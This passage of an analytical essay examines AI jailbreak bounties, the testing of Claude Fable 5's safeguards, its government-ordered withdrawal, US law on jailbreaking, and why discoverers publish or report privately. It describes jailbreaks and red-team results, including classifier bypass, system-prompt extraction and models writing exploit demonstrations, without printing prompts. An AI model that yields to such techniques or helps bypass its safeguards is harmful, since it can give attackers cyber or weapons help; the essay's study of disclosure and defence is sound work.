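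The private competition did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. The public competition received 50 times as many submissions, partly because the private one was short and Anthropic required its participants to verify themselves.

Dividing the hours by the attempts gives about 36 seconds per attempt in the public competition, and about 31 seconds in the tests that Anthropic reported in January. Some participants may have worked on a single attempt for days, but with averages this low, many attempts must have been quick. Thousands of quick attempts show that a casual user is unlikely to get through, but they are much weaker evidence about a specialist who spends a week building an attack.

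The UK AI Security Institute's specialists got further with Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task, and were still trying when Anthropic released the model.

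These results are consistent with the competitions'. The institute hadn't found a jailbreak that worked reliably on long tasks either, and the competitions judged people on completing realistic hacking tasks, so answers to single questions might not have counted. The institute also warned against judging Fable 5's robustness relative to other models by how long its work took, because it had to adapt its methods quickly to a new kind of test. Even so, the number of failed submissions gave no reason to expect that a few specialists would make this progress within days.

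Other professional testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, running behind Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an approach it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. A bounty that attracted only testers like those at 10a Labs would have found nothing, however many took part.

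The result of a jailbreak contest can depend heavily on who enters. Suppose one entrant in 500 has the skill to find a universal jailbreak, and everyone with that skill succeeds. A contest with 339 entrants, the number in February 2025, would have a 51% chance of including nobody with that skill. The entrants would then spend thousands of hours without success even though a universal jailbreak existed, and doubling their hours wouldn't help.

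The terms of a bounty also affect who enters. An NDA puts off people who build their reputations by publishing, and the experience requirement excludes talented beginners. Experts may decide that a prize they probably won't win isn't worth weeks of unpaid work. Anthropic seems to have run into this problem. The task was so difficult that it continued the private competition with hourly pay to keep participants interested. For very strong safeguards, hourly pay probably attracts experts better than a larger prize, since they get paid even when they find nothing.

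The rules also made the attacks easier to defend against. Participants had no direct software access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic acknowledges both limits, which real attackers who pay for access may not face.

Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back after a block, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 73% for Opus 4.7 and 57% for Opus 4.8 with their usual safeguards. This is better evidence that the safeguards improved, because the same attacker succeeded against the older models. A bounty could copy the method by giving participants an older model with known weaknesses alongside the new one. Failure to break the new model would then be evidence of stronger safeguards if the participants had broken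 the old one, but would mostly reflect their own ability if they had not.

Other evidence also suggests not reading too much into a bounty without winners. When the UK government announced the AI Security Institute's trends report, it said that every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. FAR.AI's *State of Jailbreaks* describes models that look robust in their system cards until people quickly post harmful outputs on Twitter, and attributes this partly to the difference between hard and easy requests. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't expect them to be unbreakable. The competition results are consistent with that expectation, but can't confirm it without more information about how many top experts took part and how long each of them tried.

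### Would a programme accept someone the provider already knows?

OpenAI's biological bounty programme requires applicants to already have a ChatGPT account, so someone OpenAI had identified as the source of a jailbreak and banned couldn't join unless it restored the account or made an exception. Anthropic has participants open a new account for testing, so losing an old one wouldn't necessarily exclude them. Its published terms don't mention earlier bans, but it can turn down any applicant.

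Applying is also harder for people who use a pseudonym, because OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and both companies require a signed NDA. A hobbyist with no employer in the field could cite their published jailbreaks as evidence of skill, but those would also show that they had broken the provider's rules. The company decides whether that helps or hurts the application.

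A person who is accepted might still not be paid for the jailbreak that led the provider to them. Anthropic pays for "novel" jailbreaks, but its terms don't define the word. If a jailbreak counts as new only when Anthropic has no copy of it, the company could refuse to pay someone because it had found their prompts in its records. Better monitoring would then reduce what honest reporters earn. It would be fairer to treat a jailbreak as new unless staff had recognised it as a jailbreak before the person reported it.

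Someone who has already published a jailbreak has a weaker claim to a reward, since other people can copy and submit it. However, the biological programme's stated aims include giving people one legitimate channel for reporting public jailbreaks, and the forum post describes a form that Anthropic introduced for this purpose in May 2025. The jailbreak had to answer a specific biological question on the form, and Anthropic promised to reply within seven days if it worked. The form didn't explicitly offer money.

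Both biological programmes work best for people who apply before they start looking for jailbreaks. Participants receive the questions only after joining, so someone who already has a jailbreak can't show in advance that it meets the standard, and any testing they did on an ordinary account was probably unauthorised. A provider that has traced a jailbreak to its discoverer and wants their help could instead pay them by the hour for testing, whether or not the original jailbreak counts as new.

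## When can a provider take legal action?

A provider can sue the person behind a jailbreak for money or a court order to stop, and it can ask prosecutors to bring criminal charges. In the United States, the main grounds are breach of contract, the federal law against computer hacking, and the federal ban on getting around digital locks on copyrighted works. Breach of contract is usually the easiest claim to prove against someone who only types prompts into their own account. The hacking law is much better suited to cases where a thief breaks into other people's accounts.

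### Breach of contract

Anyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms, which usually forbid bypassing safeguards. The provider can therefore often prove a breach from its own records, but it may gain little by doing so.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Grok, the chatbot from the company formerly called xAI, let the company close an account without notice or a refund. Anyone it removes may not use the service again, and users who break the terms must pay its losses and legal fees. Most disputes go to a court in one of two Texas counties. George Hotz, who lived in New Jersey, could argue that a California court had no power over him, but a clause like this makes that argument much harder.

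People who use Grok inside X accept X's terms instead. In December 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Pliny had spotted a ban on jailbreaking in the version due to take effect on 15 January 2026. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes the clause, which lists "'jailbreaking', 'prompt engineering, or injection'" among the forbidden ways to bypass the platform's controls. The comparable list in the 2024 terms had no such wording. On this point, X's own summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), states only that the company had added "prohibitions against interfering with the services".

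"Prompt engineering" normally just means wording a request carefully, so the clause makes sense only if it covers attempts to bypass something. Naming jailbreaking makes it harder for a user to claim they misunderstood the rule, but it doesn't increase what the provider can recover.

Damages for breach of contract normally cover the loss that the breach caused. If a hypothetical hobbyist sends 2,000 prompts that each cost the provider two cents to answer, the loss is $40, which the hobbyist's subscription may already have covered. The provider could also claim the cost of fixing its safeguards, but the hobbyist would reply that the weakness was there before they found it.

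Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. They argue that AI companies probably hold no copyright in their models' outputs and may hold none in the models themselves. Some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves people free to copy. This objection is strongest against terms that stop customers from using outputs to train a rival model, which Henderson and Lemley think are even less likely to be enforced than rules on responsible use. A ban on jailbreaking is probably more enforceable, because it restricts how someone uses the provider's computers more than what they copy.

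Terms also bind only the people who agreed to them. Someone who sees a jailbreak on X and reposts it may have no contract with the company whose model it works on.

In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley found that no model maker had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. They thought lawsuits against people who used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, to make sexual images of others without their consent would be perfect test cases. Microsoft sued Storm-2139 the same month they wrote this.

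### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, allows prosecutors to bring charges and companies to sue. Most of its offences require someone to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed their authorized access. Under one reading, breaking a website's terms of service met this requirement. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) objected that this would turn breaches of private contracts into crimes. It added that average users don't read the terms and that a clause in them is unlikely to stop a sophisticated attacker.

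The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a police database that he was allowed to use, in order to sell the information. The Court held that his bad reason for searching it did not mean he had exceeded his authorised access. A person does that only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

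A subscriber who types a forbidden request into their own account is a lot like Van Buren, because they are allowed to use the model but not for that purpose. A provider would argue that its classifiers close off part of the system and that a jailbreak enters that part without permission. The Supreme Court didn't decide in Van Buren whether a contract can make an area off limits or only a technical barrier can. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the CFAA's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question". The subscriber probably has the better argument, because they reach the same model through the same chat window whether or not their prompt is a jailbreak.

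The CFAA also forbids damaging a computer without authorisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that the law defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A jailbreak in one chat is hard to call damage because it leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. A prompt that got an AI agent to delete a company's files would fit that definition much more easily.

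A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The cost of investigating can count, so a provider that assigned several engineers to investigate a jailbreak might reach that figure even if the prompts cost it only $40. However, the Supreme Court remarked in *Van Buren* that the law is concerned with technological harms, such as corrupted files, and some courts have relied on that remark to reject civil claims.

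Companies have turned to other claims, including trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with someone else's property. In California, a company generally has to show that the interference harmed its computers or made them work less well, which one person's chats would be unlikely to do.

A ban can worsen the discoverer's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. That ruling came before *Van Buren*, and courts may now read it more narrowly. Even so, a discoverer who opens a new account after receiving such a letter takes a bigger risk than one the provider has never told to stop.

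### What federal prosecutors have promised

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department also ruled out charges in most cases where someone only went beyond what a contract allowed. The contract exception should help hobbyists more than the research exception, because they don't have to prove they were doing research.

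The policy also makes it harder for a prosecutor to act alone. Legal News (2022) reports that prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If the section advises against the charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval.

The policy doesn't protect anyone from civil lawsuits, as JD Supra notes, so a provider can still sue someone the department wouldn't charge. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who can enforce their states' own hacking laws, and a later administration can withdraw it. The research exception covers work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include testing whether a chatbot discriminates by race.

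The policy doesn't cover crimes under other laws either. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly generating certain content with a model can be illegal in some places whatever the purpose, especially if the content is images or video. A researcher who tests whether an image model will produce child abuse material may commit a crime if it does.

### The ban on circumventing access controls

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), one of the laws Sony used against Hotz, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if people ordinarily must apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to access the work. A password is the standard example. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure.

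Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, joined HackerOne and a group of academics in asking that the exemption also cover research into harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

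Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that the exemption could cover disc players with AI features, and argued that the obstacle researchers faced was the providers' terms.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended refusing the request, mainly because the research probably didn't break section 1201 in the first place. She considered three things that researchers had described doing:

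- **Opening a new account after a ban.** The researcher still logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even without permission. Breaking into the login system could be.
- **Getting around rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send.** These limits require users to hold back, not to supply information. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to space out requests.
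- **Using jailbreak prompts.** Safeguards don't ask users for any information or process before letting them in, and an almost infinite variety of prompts gets through. The system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt, so a jailbreak may defeat the purpose of a safeguard without bypassing it in the legal sense.

The Register also found that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' problem, because a provider could still close their accounts. The evidence supported her. One research team left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main jailbreak tests because repeated attempts led to suspensions, and the team didn't mention fear of the law. After his earlier bans from Midjourney, Reid Southen opened two more accounts and finished his project, and nothing suggested that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. Supporters of the exemption also pointed out that when the New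 York Times sued OpenAI, the company described the newspaper's research into its model as hacking. The Register replied that this allegation was vague and had no clear link to section 1201.

The Register also worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full. Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

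Some on the losing side were fairly happy with this result. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the office to confirm that these techniques didn't violate section 1201, and was pleased that it had now done so. Their satisfaction is reasonable, but the Register wrote only that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply, based on what she called a thin record. A court could disagree. She added that she wasn't endorsing people who opened new accounts in violation of a provider's terms.

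The Register has to consult NTIA, the Commerce Department agency behind the 2016 survey of security researchers. The two have already disagreed on one point, because NTIA thinks that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that a model was trained to keep secret would count as circumvention. This disagreement matters more for providers that hide their system prompts than for Anthropic, which publishes its own.

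The next exemptions take effect in October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the petition period closed in August 2026, and supporters of the ten classes under consideration must submit their first evidence by 7 December.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued under both the CFAA and the DMCA, but the facts of its case were very different from those the Copyright Office considered. In July 2024, according to Paganini (2025), the company discovered that someone was using stolen API keys to generate forbidden content on its Azure OpenAI Service. An API key is a password-like code that lets software use a customer's account. In a complaint filed in a Virginia federal court that December, Microsoft said the defendants had used "stolen customer credentials and custom-designed software to break into the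 computers" running the service.

The group then resold access, with detailed instructions for making the images. According to one email to Microsoft's lawyers, a relay server that connected customers to the stolen accounts had more than 3,500 users. The sender was accusing other people, so the number may be exaggerated.

In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who were developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its amended complaint alleges that the Iranian defendant had access to and controlled a web page, code repositories and stolen keys that the operation used. Microsoft had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

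The court had by then granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Judges issue such orders before deciding who is right, so these show that Microsoft's case was strong enough to justify seizing a website. They don't establish that bypassing an AI safeguard is illegal in itself. Microsoft's public account of the case ends before any final judgment.

Most of the facts that helped Microsoft would be missing from a case against a hobbyist:

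| Storm-2139, as Microsoft alleged | Why it helped Microsoft | A hobbyist using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Stole customers' API keys | Shows access without authorisation | Logs in with their own password |
| Used custom software to get past safeguards | Makes it easier to argue that the group broke in | Types words into the ordinary chat window |
| Resold access with instructions | Shows a profit and a continuing business | Keeps the jailbreak or posts it for free |
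| Depended on a website | Gives the court something to seize | Has a social media account |
| Made sexual images of real people | Shows identifiable victims | May have made nothing that harms anyone |

Only the contract claim might be easier to bring against the hobbyist than against the group. The hobbyist has agreed to the provider's terms, and the provider has a record of it. Microsoft accused the group of breaking its acceptable use policy, but a person who gets in through a stranger's account may never have agreed to that policy. However, the contract claim is also likely to bring in the least money.

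A seller whose customers use a jailbreak on their own accounts falls between the two. Nobody has stolen a key, so the hacking claim is weaker, but the provider can point to the seller's profits and argue that the seller induced customers to break their contracts.

### What a lawsuit achieves, and what it costs

A lawsuit can help a provider find out who is behind an account. Microsoft says its first filing, against unnamed defendants, helped it gather more information about the operation. Courts can also order other companies to hand over records, as they did for Sony. This is most useful against an organised group, whose members leave traces with hosting companies and payment services.

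But lawsuits are slow. Microsoft sued about five months after it discovered the stolen keys, and did not name anyone until two months after that. By contrast, Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak was public within four hours of the model's release. A court order against Pliny would not have bound the people who had already copied it. Online platforms can act without a court. PiunikaWeb reported in the same article that Reddit had banned its ChatGPT jailbreaking community under a rule usually applied to interference with normal use of the site.

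Court filings also attract attention, so Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its own to keep them from spreading further. It could do this because its case was about stolen keys and a business selling access. A provider suing over a jailbreak itself might have to show the court the prompt and ask the judge to keep it secret. The defendant could also demand internal records of how often the safeguards fail. In Microsoft's case, members of the group's online channels posted the names, personal information and, in some cases, photographs of the company's lawyers.

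The effect on researchers is harder to measure. Surveys of security researchers show that many worry about being sued, but the Copyright Office found no example of AI research that section 1201 had stopped. The office was asking about only one law, though, and people who abandon a project rarely publish the reason. NTIA gave more weight than the office did to researchers who said the law discouraged them. Suing a hobbyist would probably frighten many people who only heard about the case, including some who would otherwise have reported a jailbreak.

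A provider that sues might also lose. A cautious researcher now has to consider that jailbreaking might violate the CFAA. If a court ruled that it didn't, the provider and its competitors could no longer rely on that uncertainty to deter researchers. A warning letter costs little and carries no such risk, which gives companies a reason to threaten legal action more often than they take it.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are illegal, instead of leaving it to each company's terms. They accept that this leaves model makers with fewer tools against misuse. In one example of public enforcement, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The suit concerned what the owners did with the models, so it didn't depend on whether anyone had broken a provider's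 terms. A provider that traces a jailbreak to someone making such images can give its records to the authorities without having to argue that jailbreaking itself is illegal.

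## Why do some discoverers publish while others report privately?

People who try to break language models say they do it mainly out of curiosity and for fun. Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski found this in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) by interviewing 28 such people from a wide range of backgrounds. They used grounded theory, building their explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. Some interviewees also worried about the harm that language models could do.

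They also found that people who attack models depend heavily on one another's work. That alone may explain why some of them publish, since a hobbyist who learned from other people's posted prompts will probably want to post some too.

The study contains little evidence about abusers, because Inie and her colleagues defined the activity they studied as non-malicious. It also came out before Anthropic began offering five-figure jailbreak bounties in 2024, so money may matter more to discoverers now than it did to their interviewees.

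A provider that knows why someone looked for a jailbreak still doesn't know what that person will do with it. A curious person may be satisfied once the jailbreak works and never mention it. Someone who wants status needs an audience, and someone who thinks companies shouldn't restrict their models will want other people to have the prompt. A person who worries about safety might report privately to keep the jailbreak from abusers, but go public if the provider ignores them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some people publish in retaliation, or to force a quick fix.

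Several motives can also lead to the same post. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Pliny the Prompter, who had jailbroken GPT-4o on launch day, announced on X that gpt-oss was "liberated" and said it had helped with subjects including drugs and weapons. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) notes that OpenAI was running a $500,000 challenge for reports of new risks in the same models. Pliny might have posted out of a belief in unrestricted AI, a wish for attention, or both. The prize money evidently didn't persuade Pliny to wait, but waiting would have achieved less than usual, because OpenAI can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

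### Fable 5 from launch to withdrawal

The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 led to a public claim and a private report within days of each other, and the private report had much greater consequences.

Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. When a Fable user asks for something in a high-risk area such as cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection.

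Soon after the release, Pliny announced that Fable, too, was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was Fable's system prompt. Anthropic replied that none of this demonstrated a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. In its view, Pliny's prompts had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses.

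The two sides were partly using different definitions. Jailbreaking a model ordinarily means getting it to give an answer it was trained to refuse, but Anthropic used the word only for getting serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The automatic switch to Opus 4.8 could also explain why Pliny posted another model's answers, perhaps without realising it. Anthropic said it had searched recent usage and found no sign of anyone getting dangerous content past its safeguards. Outsiders can't check that search, but Pliny's screenshots don't contradict its result.

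Researchers at Amazon were also testing Fable that week. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

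At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to get government approval before offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

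Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes agency heads gradually approving the company's changes. Fable returned on 1 July.

### What triggered the directive?

David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his claim that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take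 both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details.

Much of this is compatible. Anthropic already had a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, so it could have known about the technique without knowing why the government considered it a threat to national security. It also could not have fixed the jailbreak in 90 minutes, since training a new classifier and getting the government to lift the controls took more than two weeks. By Friday afternoon, "fix it or withdraw it" meant "withdraw it" in practice, and Amodei may well have refused to do that for a jailbreak he considered minor.

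Other reports suggest that some officials already wanted controls for a different reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, published by Semafor, concerned Mythos, not Fable, and left it unclear who had obtained access or how. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The same report says the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. If so, Jassy's call may have settled an existing argument.

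Politics may also have contributed. Anthropic had been fighting the administration over how the Pentagon could use its models, and Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive. After Amazon reported the jailbreak, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bug bounty, to assess it. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Axios that asking her might have worsened the dispute, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat".

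Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior government officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several companies had jailbroken Fable. If one of them had found something worse than Amazon did, the directive would be easier to understand. But the public argument about severity has been almost entirely about Amazon's finding.

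This uncertainty makes it hard to say what the Amazon report caused. The directive came a day later, but several other things happening at the time might also have led to controls.

### How serious was Amazon's finding?

Moussouris thought the controls were a mistake. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, she explains that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused one request to examine the code but carried out another that a programmer might routinely make. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work that any useful model must be able to do.

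Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic had chosen her to read it. She said the company wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, reached a similar view after talking to technical staff involved in the dispute. He organised an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who signed hadn't read the paper, so their signatures are better evidence of how much they valued the models than of anything about the jailbreak itself.

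The opposing argument is that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker can use the same answer. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly concerned about Fable writing "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Fable had done this once in Amazon's tests. Anthropic gave the same problem to other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

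One of those models was Opus 4.8, which now answers when the new classifier blocks a request to Fable. Unless Opus's own safeguards prevent it, an attacker who tries Amazon's technique today could get similar help from Opus, so it is doubtful that the fix has prevented much harm. But the fix has had the drawback Moussouris predicted, since Anthropic says the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

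Anthropic's tests don't show what the technique would get out of Fable on a harder problem, because the known and planted flaws that weaker models also found may have been easy to find. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* proposes testing this on unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If Fable gave no advantage, Anthropic would be right that the jailbreak was minor.

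Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute had already gone further than Amazon, sometimes getting Fable to carry out several steps of an attack. That work didn't lead to a withdrawal. The institute was testing in cooperation with Anthropic, whereas a chief executive took Amazon's finding to a cabinet member. Officials may have been reacting partly to who told them about the jailbreak, as well as to what it could do.

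### Pliny keeps one back

Amazon's researchers hadn't posted anything on X, but their report helped take Fable away from everyone who used it. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked that the company had "snitched", and that others were sorry they had never had the chance to use the model.

On 24 July, about three weeks after Fable's return, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but said he was withholding it because he feared "more model bans". He apparently meant governments taking models offline, as had just happened with Fable. Pliny had briefly lost an account in 2025, but a banned discoverer can open another one. When a government takes a model offline, everyone loses access, including the discoverer and the people who read their posts.

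Fear of a model ban gives people a reason to keep quiet even when they don't expect the provider to punish them. A provider's safe harbor wouldn't help, because the provider can't promise what a government will do. The fear could also discourage private reports, since Amazon's report was private.

Pliny's explanation fits the timing, but he may have had other reasons. Announcing a jailbreak without showing the prompt still brings attention, and it avoids a repeat of June, when he posted his evidence and Anthropic disputed it. Other people can't test the jailbreak, so they can't tell whether it was really universal.

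Withholding the prompt at least kept it from abusers. But a provider that learns about a jailbreak only from an announcement has little to work with unless it can find the test in its own records. The jailbreak could keep working until someone less scrupulous found it. If governments respond to reports by removing models, they may hear about fewer jailbreaks even though just as many exist.

Providers have a similar reason to keep jailbreaks quiet. One person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios that it had created a "de-facto licensing regime", in which companies would avoid crossing the White House. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. A company that has made no such promise might prefer to keep them secret.

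### Secrecy and the severity score

Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Anthropic adds this score to those for three other criteria to get an overall level. If each criterion has a maximum of 4, a hypothetical jailbreak that scores 3, 2 and 2 on the others totals 7 while its discoverer keeps it confidential. Posting it would raise its discoverability score to 4 and its total to 11.

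Giving secret jailbreaks a lower score is reasonable as a measure of immediate risk, because abusers can't use a technique they have never seen. But Anthropic also proposes to use the scale to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks. A provider may then treat a report as less urgent because the discoverer kept the jailbreak secret, and the discoverer could make it more urgent by publishing. If providers eventually base rewards on the scale as well, secrecy would also cost the discoverer money. Providers could avoid this by basing rewards on the score the jailbreak would get if it were public.

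The zero also depends on whom Anthropic trusts, and the draft doesn't define a trusted reporter. Amazon would presumably qualify, since it is an investor and is helping to develop the scale, but a pseudonymous hobbyist who makes the same promise might not.

Keeping a technique secret doesn't lower its score if it is "so easy to find that it might as well be public". Amazon's technique was probably almost that easy to find, if it resembled an ordinary programming request as closely as Moussouris said. Secrecy wouldn't have stopped other people from finding it by accident.

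### Reports that went nowhere

A private report is only useful if somebody at the company acts on it. xAI's bounty programme excludes problems with the model and refers people to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper used that route to report his universal jailbreak and got only an automated reply.

Well-connected organisations have more success with private reports, but they still run into problems. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. In their experience, getting a company's attention has often meant contacting someone they know on the right team. Most hobbyists don't have such contacts.

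Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but doesn't guarantee that it will act on a submission. Neither tool has a place to describe the technique, so even an attentive reviewer would see one bad answer and might not realise that the same method produced many others. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

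They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a company acknowledges a report and someone later gets hurt, the victim's lawyers could use the acknowledgement to argue that the company knew about the danger and was negligent. AI companies do think about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited companies' liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, though it later retreated from that position. Nothing shows that this was why xAI didn't answer Barton-Cooper, and it may simply have neglected its inbox.

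In another case, the company did respond at first. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises what a researcher told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, which then explained how to make petrol bombs and methamphetamine and gave advice on enriching uranium for weapons. He reported the two that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing, he tried one of them again, and the same prompts still worked. He says nobody at Anthropic answered his messages about it.

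"Resolved" may have meant that Anthropic had closed the report, not that it had fixed the problem. The company may also have blocked the jailbreak on one model, only for a later one to be vulnerable again, much as Sony's old flaw came back on the PlayStation 5. The researcher argues that even a simple blocklist would have caught prompts he had already submitted. But a blocklist would have been a weak fix, because it is easy to evade by changing a few words. Still, testing old reports against each new model takes little work, and a provider that did so could find out which of its fixes had failed before a frustrated researcher went to a magazine.

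The case doesn't show that being ignored made him publish the technique. He calls the jailbreak "Inception", and the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described a jailbreak by that name in April 2025. If it is the same one, the method was public long before he complained about unanswered emails. Anthropic's silence explains his separate decision to go to the press about how the company handled his report.

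Amazon's case is also ambiguous. It told Anthropic first, and officials later accused Anthropic of having dismissed the report as isolated, so Amazon may have gone to the government because its private report had failed. But according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy mentioned the finding within days of the launch, on a call he had scheduled for another purpose. He may not have been trying to go over Anthropic's head.

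### Do permanent NDAs push people to publish?

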